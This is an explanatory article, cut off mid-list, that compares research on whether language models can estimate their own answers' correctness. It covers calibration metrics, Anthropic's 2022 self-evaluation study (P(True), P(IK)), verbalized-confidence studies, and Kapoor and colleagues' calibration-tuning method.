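# Must language models be taught to know what they don't know? Sanyam Kapoor's calibration-tuning and Anthropic's 2022 self-evaluation study

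## What calibrated confidence is and how it is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can estimate how likely their own answers are to be right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, July 2022) reported that large models mostly can, given the right prompt. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, June 2024) replied that prompting alone is not enough and that models need training on graded answers.

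The 2024 paper has ten authors. Sanyam Kapoor and Nate Gruver, both then at New York University, are equal first authors, and a coin flip decided whose name came first. Kapoor's CV lists a PhD in data science from the same university, finished in May 2025 under Andrew Gordon Wilson, the paper's last author. The CV also lists a job since July 2025 as a research scientist at the chip maker NVIDIA, working on reasoning in language models.

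Both papers are about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives 70% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 700 of them are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. A model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help users tell which answers are wrong.

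Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever the scores' actual values. An editor who has time to check only a tenth of a model's answers needs discrimination to find the ones most likely to be wrong. Calibration matters more to a doctor deciding whether 80% confidence is high enough to act on.

### Scoring confidence

For each answer, every score in this field uses a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

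To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between accuracy and mean confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An ECE of 0 is perfect. The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

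$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer scores 0.25. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Uninformative confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

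Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% to its six right answers and 70% to its four wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.202 |

Model A's answers all fall in one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the gap is zero. Every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. Model B has a gap of 0.1 in its 90% bin, where all six answers are right, and a gap of 0.7 in its 70% bin, where all four are wrong. The average gap, weighted by bin size, is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. The right answer has the higher confidence in all 24 right–wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 1. The Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.202.

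Model A gets a perfect ECE even though its confidence doesn't help find the four errors, and Model B gets a perfect AUROC even though every answer it gives 70% confidence is wrong. Model B is arguably more useful, because a user who grades a few of its answers will soon notice that the 70% ones are wrong and can then discard them.

Both loopholes are general. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model can push its ECE toward zero just by predicting its average accuracy every time, while adding the same amount to every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged. The Brier score is harder to game because it is a *proper scoring rule*: in expectation, only the true probabilities minimize it. But it depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Kadavath and colleagues ran into this on a test of writing Python functions, where their small models failed almost every time and so got good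 Brier scores almost for free. (A model that is right 2% of the time and always reports 2% scores about 0.02.)

In real measurements too, a method can rank answers better but be worse calibrated. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares methods for extracting confidence from models. In one set of its results, a score based on perplexity, which adjusts the probability of an answer's text for its length, ranked answers somewhat better than the unadjusted probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.68. But its ECE was far worse, at 0.74 against 0.52. Accuracy is also a poor guide to calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored 15 models on 200 questions by Brier score, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a calibrated-random baseline.

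Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on the bins. If all of Model B's answers are put into one bin running from 50% to 100%, mean confidence is 0.82 and accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE drops from 0.34 to 0.22 even though the model hasn't changed. Kapoor and colleagues use equally spaced bins. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses fifteen of equal width. Comparing ECEs across papers is therefore riskier than comparing them within one paper.

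The outcome $y_i$ can also be hard to determine. A program can grade a multiple-choice answer by checking one letter, but when a model answers an open-ended question in its own words, someone has to decide whether "NYC" matches "New York City". Kapoor and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to grade these answers after comparing graders on five subjects. Its accuracy estimates differed from those of human graders by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 16.8 for simply searching the response for the reference answer. GPT-4 differed by only 4.5 points, but they chose GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was cheaper and faster. ECE on open-ended questions therefore reflects some grading error as well as any miscalibration in the model.

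Most benchmarks already have graded outcomes, so reporting calibration takes little extra work, but developers rarely do it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### Where the confidence number comes from

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. When the answer to a question is a single letter, the probability of that letter can be used directly as a confidence score. Some models do not expose these probabilities to outsiders.

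Longer answers are harder. The probability of a whole answer to a question $q$ is what one gets by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, each given the question and the tokens before it:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(w_1 \mid q) \times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

The probability a model assigns to a string of words differs from the probability that the claim is true. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, it has a 95% chance of answering Paris, but no single string has a probability above 50%. Longer sentences also score lower, even when they are true. Six tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.53, and twelve to 0.28.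 Averaging per token, as perplexity does, mostly corrects for length but not for the many possible phrasings, so an odd wording of a correct fact still gets a low score.

One way around this is to sample several answers and measure how often they agree. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second LLM to reduce each answer to a short standard form, so that all the Paris answers count together. The share of answers in the largest group is the confidence. Kapoor and colleagues' baseline draws ten samples and has another model judge which of them match the main answer, so each confidence score requires ten extra answers. The result also depends on the sampling settings. If the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), all ten samples are identical and agreement is 100% regardless of the question. Agreement would also be high if the model gave a wrong answer a high probability.

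P(True), which takes less computation, is the probability a model assigns to "True" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct. In Kadavath and colleagues' version, the prompt contains the question (who was the first US president?), the model's own answer (George Washington) and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The confidence is the probability on "(A)". Because the verdict is one token, the probability is no longer split among the many phrasings of the answer. The prompt can be *zero-shot*, with no worked examples, or *few-shot*, with several other questions, each followed by a proposed answer and the correct verdict.

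The model can also write its confidence as text, such as "80%" or "likely", which is called verbalized confidence. This method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with any chatbot, and it usually gives the only confidence score an ordinary user could see. Sometimes no probability can be extracted from the reply, and Kapoor and colleagues had to record 50% in those cases. A bigger problem is that the scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents answering questions, describes models that routinely reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in that range, while Anthropic's Fable 5 spread them out more. Scores that hardly vary have the same problem as Model A's, and in this audit they were also too high.

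Whether a model abstains also gives some information about whether its answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, several reasoning models first answered questions and later had the chance to abstain. In all sixteen combinations of model and dataset, they abstained more often on questions they had first answered incorrectly.

The remaining source is a predictor trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Kadavath and colleagues trained one to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that the model will answer correctly, which they call P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers per question and used the share that were right as the target. This can mislead in odd cases. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, suggested the request "Name a composite integer" between 1 and 100. A model picking numbers at random would be right about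 three times in four and would appear to know a good deal. In calibration-tuning, the method of Kapoor and colleagues, the predictor gets the proposed answer as well as the question.

Such predictors usually rely on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. Changing all of a large model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) takes a lot of computing power. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

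A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse, so the claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the signal and the kind of question.

### Human feedback and temperature scaling

A language model's initial training on text teaches it to predict tokens, which favors accurate token probabilities. Most models that people use are then trained further. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model toward responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues looked briefly at one RLHF model, and its multiple-choice probabilities seemed badly miscalibrated. This did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on the behavior that earns the most reward.

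The repair they tried was temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number $T$ first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities toward uniform, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. Researchers choose $T$ using graded examples kept separate from the test. Chuan Guo and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), called this method the simplest and fastest of those they compared, and often the most effective. A single value, $T = 2.5$, largely fixed the RLHF model's calibration on three evaluations.

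Model B illustrates the limits of temperature scaling. If we treat each confidence as a choice between "true" and "false", setting $T = 2.5$ lowers its 90% to about 71% and its 70% to about 58%. The order doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 1. The Brier score improves slightly, to 0.188, but the ECE worsens to 0.41 because the right answers now have too little confidence. No temperature can lower the 70% below 50%, although every one of those answers is wrong. Kapoor and colleagues apply temperature scaling before they report ECE in their main comparison of methods, so the calibration gaps they find there are those that remain after temperature scaling.

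## The case that models can be asked how sure they are

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a language model could check its own answers. They used four models of the same design, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion weights. Except in one side experiment with RLHF, these were plain text predictors with no training as assistants. They planned to start with multiple choice, where confidence is easy to measure, and work up to open-ended questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

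### Multiple choice and "none of the above"

The format that worked best lists the options with letters and has the model answer with one letter. On BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, the probabilities the largest models gave their answers closely matched how often those answers were right. Calibration improved with model size, and again when the prompt included five worked examples. It was also good on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on LogiQA, a logic test that the models found difficult. It was worse when the model had to write out an option in full, which brings back the problem that one answer can be phrased in many ways.

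A multiple-choice probability only compares the options offered, however. A model can put 90% on option (B) because the other options look absurd, even if it can't tell whether (B) is true. To test whether models can make this harder judgment, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" in MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. Accuracy dropped sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model picked "none of the above" too rarely, and giving it twenty worked examples didn't help.

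Later and much larger models had the same weakness. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models with up to 671 billion weights. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, accuracy typically fell by 30 to 50%, whatever the model's size. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 90.1% to 60.3%. Accuracy fell least in mathematics, probably because a model can work out the answer first and then see that it isn't listed. Fine-tuning on such questions raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7%. But when "none of the above" was a wrong option, the same model's accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so it may partly have learned just to pick that option more often.

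Kadavath and colleagues then showed models one answer at a time and asked whether it was true. They used the correct option and one random wrong option from each multiple-choice question. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on these, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. It could apparently judge an answer without seeing the other options, at least when a person had written it.

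In a side experiment with RLHF, a temperature of 2.5 mostly corrected the multiple-choice probabilities, which gave some hope that calibration would survive further training. But Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that no temperature could correct.

### P(True): asking a model about its own answer

P(True) applies the true/false question to the model's own answers. The model first answers a question at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. A new prompt then repeats the question, gives that answer and the two options, and ends with "The proposed answer is:" so that the next token should be "(A)" or "(B)".

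A second version also shows the model five of its own samples. In the paper's example, which concerns the third US president, the prompt lists James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington as "brainstormed ideas". The model must then judge whether James Monroe is right. The list gives the model some of the information that agreement among samples would provide, and here it also includes the correct answer. This version did clearly better on short answers, such as trivia and arithmetic. It helped less with code and multi-step math problems.

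For the 52-billion-parameter model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size, which Kadavath and colleagues took as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. Models of every size were nevertheless better at sorting smaller models' answers into right and wrong than at sorting their own. That makes sense, since a model's own mistakes are answers to which it assigned enough probability to generate them.

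The main limit, as the paper reports, is that zero-shot P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically lay close to 50%, though the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones quite well. Even the "zero-shot" prompt contained six fixed examples, but they didn't come from the task being tested. Good calibration required few-shot prompts, with up to twenty examples from the same task.

Those examples are marked right or wrong, so someone has to grade twenty answers for each new kind of question. The model's weights don't change, but it now uses these graded answers as well as its original training, and in that sense the successful version of P(True) includes a little teaching.

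Without such examples, P(True) has done poorly in recent tests. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, measured AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.71 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on three sets of questions. A model with 3 billion weights scored 0.57 to 0.67 and beat GPT-4.1 on two of the three. This doesn't fit the earlier finding that self-evaluation improves with size, but the models came from different developers and so differed in more than size.

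In one variation, they showed each model several of its own answers plus "none of the above", and lowered the confidence score when the model gave that option a high probability. This improved the ranking in eleven of twelve comparisons. A model can pick "none of the above" too rarely and still give it more probability when all its answers are wrong.

The results were worse still on questions about data tables. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports P(True) AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for three models. For the Gemini model, P(True) was at chance (0.51), while asking for a confidence number gave an AUROC of 0.81.

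### P(IK): predicting success from the question

P(True) is about a particular answer. For P(IK), which needs only the question, Kadavath and colleagues used training from the start.

If 20 of the 30 sampled answers to a question were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then attached a *value head* to the model, a small extra output that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the question and produces one number. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the head. For this question, training minimizes

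$$L(p) = -20\log p - 10\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 20/30$, the share of right answers. (They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains.)

The 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated on new questions from TriviaQA, the trivia set used for training, and had an AUROC of 0.864. This ability transferred unevenly to other tasks. In the table below, "four tasks" means the training data also included arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA, where the model supplies a missing word in a passage. GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was in neither training set.

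| Tested on | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its confidence estimates were inaccurate, as the large drop in its Brier score after further training shows. On LAMBADA it gave low confidence to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always reporting 50%. Broader training helped on GSM8K, the fairest test of transfer, although the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

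P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, without being trained to. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model put its chance of answering correctly at 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%. On math problems, correct hints raised P(IK) more than wrong ones, and hints meant for a different problem lowered it. These results are hard to explain if P(IK) depends only on a question's topic. However, a comparison of two models gave only weak evidence that P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows.

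Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found a similar signal without changing the model. They trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations after it has read the question. Probes trained on trivia predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions better than the model's verbalized confidence did. Like P(IK), the probes need graded answers for training. The 2022 paper only partly supports the view that asking is enough, because P(IK), one of its two main methods, is a form of training.

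### Asking chatbots for a number

By 2023 most people were using chatbots trained with RLHF, often without access to token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether these models could write down how confident they were. The models were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat. They answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (a set of science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA, this time without multiple-choice options.

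In the one-stage prompt, the model gives its best guess and a probability in the same reply. In the two-stage prompt, it answers first, then gives the probability in response to a second request. The top-*k* prompt asks for *k* guesses, each with a probability, and uses the most probable one. The idea comes from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident if they first consider reasons they might be wrong. As a baseline, Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers and took the share that matched the most common one.

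For GPT-4, all the one-stage prompts had a lower ECE than this baseline:

| GPT-4's ECE | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

The improvement on TriviaQA is smaller than it looks. ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024, but the Brier score (after temperature scaling) rose slightly, from 0.077 to 0.084. Tian and colleagues' measure of ranking also got slightly worse, from 0.950 to 0.937. This measure, which they call AUC, is the average accuracy from answering only the most confident 1%, 2%, 3% of questions and so on up to all of them, so it differs from AUROC. If a model gets 90% of its answers right, a random ranking already scores about 0.9, so a high score on easy questions is weak evidence that the model's confidence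 separates right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, which was much harder, asking GPT-4 how sure it was improved its ranking from 0.462 to 0.622.

Other models benefited less consistently. Claude 1's ECE on SciQ rose from 0.216 to 0.265 when it gave one guess with a probability. Llama 2's ECE on TriviaQA fell by half, but its ranking got clearly worse. The wording of the request could also matter a lot. ChatGPT's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.068 with the one-stage prompt and 0.131 with the two-stage one. Asking the model to reason step by step (*chain-of-thought* prompting) didn't help.

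Phrases such as "highly likely" worked about as well as numbers. Tian and colleagues converted them to probabilities using a survey of what 123 people took such phrases to mean. They also tried replacing the survey values with how often answers given with each phrase were correct on a separate set of questions. This cut GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.241 to 0.082, but it again relied on graded answers.

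Tian and colleagues also tested a version of P(True), but only on ChatGPT. Its ECE was 0.164 on TriviaQA, 0.312 on SciQ and 0.470 on TruthfulQA. Asking for one guess with a probability gave 0.068, 0.234 and 0.389. Only two verbalized methods, both using two-stage prompts, did worse than P(True) on any dataset, and they did so only on SciQ. But this wasn't a very fair test of Kadavath and colleagues' method. The prompt had no worked examples, and Kadavath and colleagues had already found that P(True) was badly calibrated without them. And because ChatGPT's token probabilities were unavailable, Tian and colleagues had to estimate the probability of "True" by sampling, which is less precise.

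All of this concerns short factual answers. Tian and colleagues left open whether the results would hold for reasoning or for longer texts.

### A partial dissent

Xiong, Hu and colleagues studied the same problem at about the same time and were less optimistic. Their paper, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024), tests GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B on eight datasets, whose subjects include arithmetic, dates, law and business ethics.

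They split the process into three parts. One is the prompt, which can be a plain request for an answer and a confidence, a top-*k* prompt, or a request to assess the answer in a separate chat. Another is how to get several responses to the same question: by repeating it, rephrasing it, or adding a misleading hint to see whether the model changes its answer. The last is how to combine the responses. The simplest way is to count how many agree. A second way, Avg-Conf, weights each response by its stated confidence $C_i$:

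$$C = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}\, C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

Here $\tilde{Y}$ is the answer under assessment and $\hat{Y}_i$ is the answer in response $i$. Suppose a model answers "35" three times, with confidences of 90%, 80% and 90%, and "40" twice, with confidences of 80% and 60%. Agreement gives "35" a confidence of 60%, and Avg-Conf gives it 260/400, or 65%. A third method, Pair-Rank, uses only the order in which the model lists its guesses. If "35" comes before "40" in four lists out of five and there are no other answers, "35" gets 80%.

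With the plain prompt, models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, nearly always in multiples of five. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models are imitating how people talk about confidence. Stronger models did better, with average ECE falling from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4 and average AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.63. But an AUROC of 0.63 is still poor for finding wrong answers, which Xiong and colleagues call failure prediction.

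They also show how a low ECE can hide this. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 got 93.6% of GSM8K problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but as with Model A, the confidence scores couldn't help anyone find the errors. Better prompts often lowered ECE by raising accuracy closer to the stated confidence, which hardly changed.

Repeated sampling improved discrimination more but required extra computation. For GPT-3.5, measuring agreement among five responses raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.93 on GSM8K, but the AUROC reached only 0.66 on professional law. For GPT-4, Pair-Rank lowered average ECE to 0.069 (and to 0.028 on the best of six datasets), but average AUROC stayed near 0.67 with all three ways of combining responses.

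Xiong and colleagues also compared verbalized confidence with "white-box" methods, which need access to a model's token probabilities. They call the gap narrow, with an AUROC of 0.522 for verbalized confidence and 0.605 for white-box methods. The comparison covers only GPT-3 on five datasets, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4's token probabilities would have done. It also didn't include a trained predictor such as P(IK). The gap is narrow partly because both methods did badly, and verbalized confidence was barely better than guessing.

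Xiong and colleagues also think models can be asked how sure they are, but they don't think the results are good enough yet. They rely entirely on prompts and sampling, and they recommend asking for several guesses, repeating the question, and combining the responses with Avg-Conf or Pair-Rank. They expect models to get better at stating confidence, but they point out that no method consistently did best. Much of their disagreement with Tian and colleagues comes from what each group measured. Tian and colleagues mostly report better calibration on factual questions, while the most discouraging results in Xiong and colleagues' paper are for discrimination, often on reasoning or specialist knowledge.

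The evidence from newer models is mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that they stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The researchers checked these estimates against US life tables. Models sold as reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.150 for ordinary chat models, and gave round numbers less often. But in the hardest version, which required a guess within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the true chance was about 10%.

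Models also still give wrong answers with high confidence. In one part of the audit in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, models from six companies gave 167 wrong answers and stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of them.

The best recent results from simply asking models how sure they are come from *ConfidenceBench*, which Kapoor co-wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, and a model that guessed at random among the four options and always reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Within each model family, larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. But five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

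## Kapoor's case that models must be taught

### The argument from imitation

A language model is first trained to predict what people wrote. Kapoor and colleagues infer that this training can at best produce a model that reproduces the full range of writers in its data. Much of that text comes from non-experts, and most people are badly calibrated on subjects they don't know well. A model that imitates these writers closely will also imitate their misplaced confidence, so expecting good confidence scores without further intervention may be too optimistic.

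This argument works best for verbalized confidence. If people who write "I'm 90% sure" are right 70% of the time, a good imitator will write "90%" in the same places and be wrong about as often. The argument is weaker for the probabilities a model assigns. Kapoor and colleagues accept that ordinary training should encourage calibration over individual tokens. A model that imitates a crowd can also be better calibrated than most of the people in it, because where writers disagree about an answer, the model's samples will tend to vary too.

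Later evidence supports this objection. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models, which have had only the initial training, on open-ended questions. They measured a model's confidence by how many of its sampled answers had the same meaning, and found that the models were well calibrated without being trained for it. So imitation doesn't always produce bad calibration. But most people use chatbots, not base models, and they also found that instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning each break this calibration.

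Kapoor and colleagues concede that RLHF could help if it penalized bad calibration, but they say this would be akin to fine-tuning on graded answers. "Taught" in their title therefore covers more than their own method. This broad meaning makes their claim harder to refute. A commercial chatbot that does well on a test such as *ConfidenceBench* is a counterexample only if its developer didn't reward good calibration during training, and outsiders usually can't check that.

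They also tested prompting directly, on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. Anyone can download these models' weights, so they could compare prompting and training on the same model. The questions came from MMLU, with the answer options removed so that the models had to answer in their own words.

Two prompting methods, a zero-shot true/false question and a request for a percentage, gave poorly calibrated confidence, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. AUROC rose slightly with accuracy, but the best prompted model still scored much lower than the worst fine-tuned model, Llama 2 7B. Perplexity also did badly. But on multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen letter separated correct answers from incorrect ones well, and did so better in stronger models.

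### How calibration-tuning works

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues first presented the method in *Calibration-Tuning*, at a workshop on uncertainty in language processing in March 2024. They used Kadavath and colleagues' idea of asking the model about its own answer, and added training. The longer paper followed in June and appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in December.

The model first answers a large set of questions with known answers. Its responses are then graded, the open-ended ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is instructed to ignore small differences in format but reject any response that offers two different answers. One example in the NeurIPS paper asks for the word for moving quickly on foot with both feet sometimes off the ground. A simple text search would accept the answer "a bank run" because it contains the correct word, "run", but a good grader should reject it.

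The model then sees the question and its own answer again, followed by a query:

> Is the proposed answer correct?
> (i) no
> (ii) yes

Training adjusts the model so that its reply matches the grade. Afterwards, the confidence score is the probability of "ii", counting only the probability on "i" and "ii". The loss, which training minimizes, is

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(C \mid P, Q, \hat{A}, U) + \kappa \cdot \text{JSD}(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

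Here $C$ is the grade, $P$ the few-shot prompt, $Q$ the question, $\hat{A}$ the model's answer and $U$ the query. The model's weights are $\theta_0$ before calibration-tuning and $\theta$ during it. The constant $\kappa$ sets the strength of the second term, and the workshop paper uses $\kappa = 1$.

The first term penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the answer is wrong and the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. At 60%, it is about 0.9. Each label is only yes or no, but the model can still learn intermediate confidences, for the same reason as in P(IK) training. Among answers the model can't tell apart, the average loss is lowest when its probability of "yes" equals the share that are right.

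The second term keeps the model from drifting. Calibration-tuning changes the weights that also produce the answers, so the model could move away from the one whose answers were graded. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ are by comparing each with their average, $m$:

$$\text{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}$$

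The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) penalty is zero if the two distributions are the same. Suppose the original model gave "Paris" 90% and one alternative 10%, and the tuned model gives each 50%. The average of the two distributions is 70% and 30%, and the penalty is about 0.10. The penalty applies only to the tokens of the reference answer. Kapoor and colleagues also tried KL divergence directly, in both directions, but JSD worked better.

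Averaged over six models, the penalty lowered calibration error (ECE) from 0.299 to 0.108 but hardly changed AUROC, which was 0.702 without it and 0.716 with it. So training without the penalty still taught the models to rank their answers about as well, but their confidence values were far off.

### The first results

The workshop experiments mostly used Llama 2 7B. Kapoor and colleagues first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions, which raised its MMLU accuracy from 31.4% to 49.3%, and then applied calibration-tuning with other datasets. They compared several ways of getting a confidence score on MMLU's multiple-choice questions:

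| Source of the confidence score | ECE |
|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 0.228 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on other datasets | 0.310 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on MMLU training questions | 0.125 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.299 |
| Classifier on the model's frozen internal features | 0.203 |
| Yes/no query without calibration-tuning | 0.153 |
| Yes/no query after calibration-tuning | 0.121 |

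Contextual calibration replaces the question with an empty one such as "N/A", finds the adjustment that makes all the options equally likely, and applies that adjustment to the real question. The frozen-feature classifier takes its input from the model's last layer and leaves the model unchanged.

Much of the improvement came from simply asking the yes/no question, which gave an ECE of 0.153 without training. Training lowered it only to 0.121. Temperature scaling did almost as well when fitted on MMLU's own training questions, but it made calibration worse when fitted on other datasets. Calibration-tuning didn't need MMLU examples, which is an advantage for anyone who doesn't know in advance what users will ask.

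Training made a clearer difference to the verdicts. Before calibration-tuning, the model's "yes" or "no" was right 53% of the time. It would have scored 51% by always replying "no", since about half its answers were wrong. After calibration-tuning, its verdicts were right 64% of the time.

In the workshop paper, Kapoor and colleagues also tested the method on open-ended questions, using Llama 2 13B Chat. Although all the training questions were multiple choice, ECE improved in 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects. They warn against reading too much into this. In some subjects the model's verdicts were still poor, and calibration improved partly because the model had become more cautious. Model A does something close to this, lowering ECE without giving users much help in finding errors.

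### Probe, LoRA and LoRA + Prompt

The NeurIPS paper trains on open-ended answers as well and asks how much of the model has to change. Kapoor and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, along with the chat version of each. The training data were about 20,000 questions from 16 existing datasets, including science exams, common-sense puzzles and reading comprehension. They set aside 2,000 examples for temperature scaling and compared three kinds of predictor:

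- **Probe** trains a small neural network on the model's last-layer features after the model has read the question and answer. The model doesn't change.
- **LoRA** adds the same small network but also trains low-rank matrices inside the model, so that its internal features can adapt to the task.
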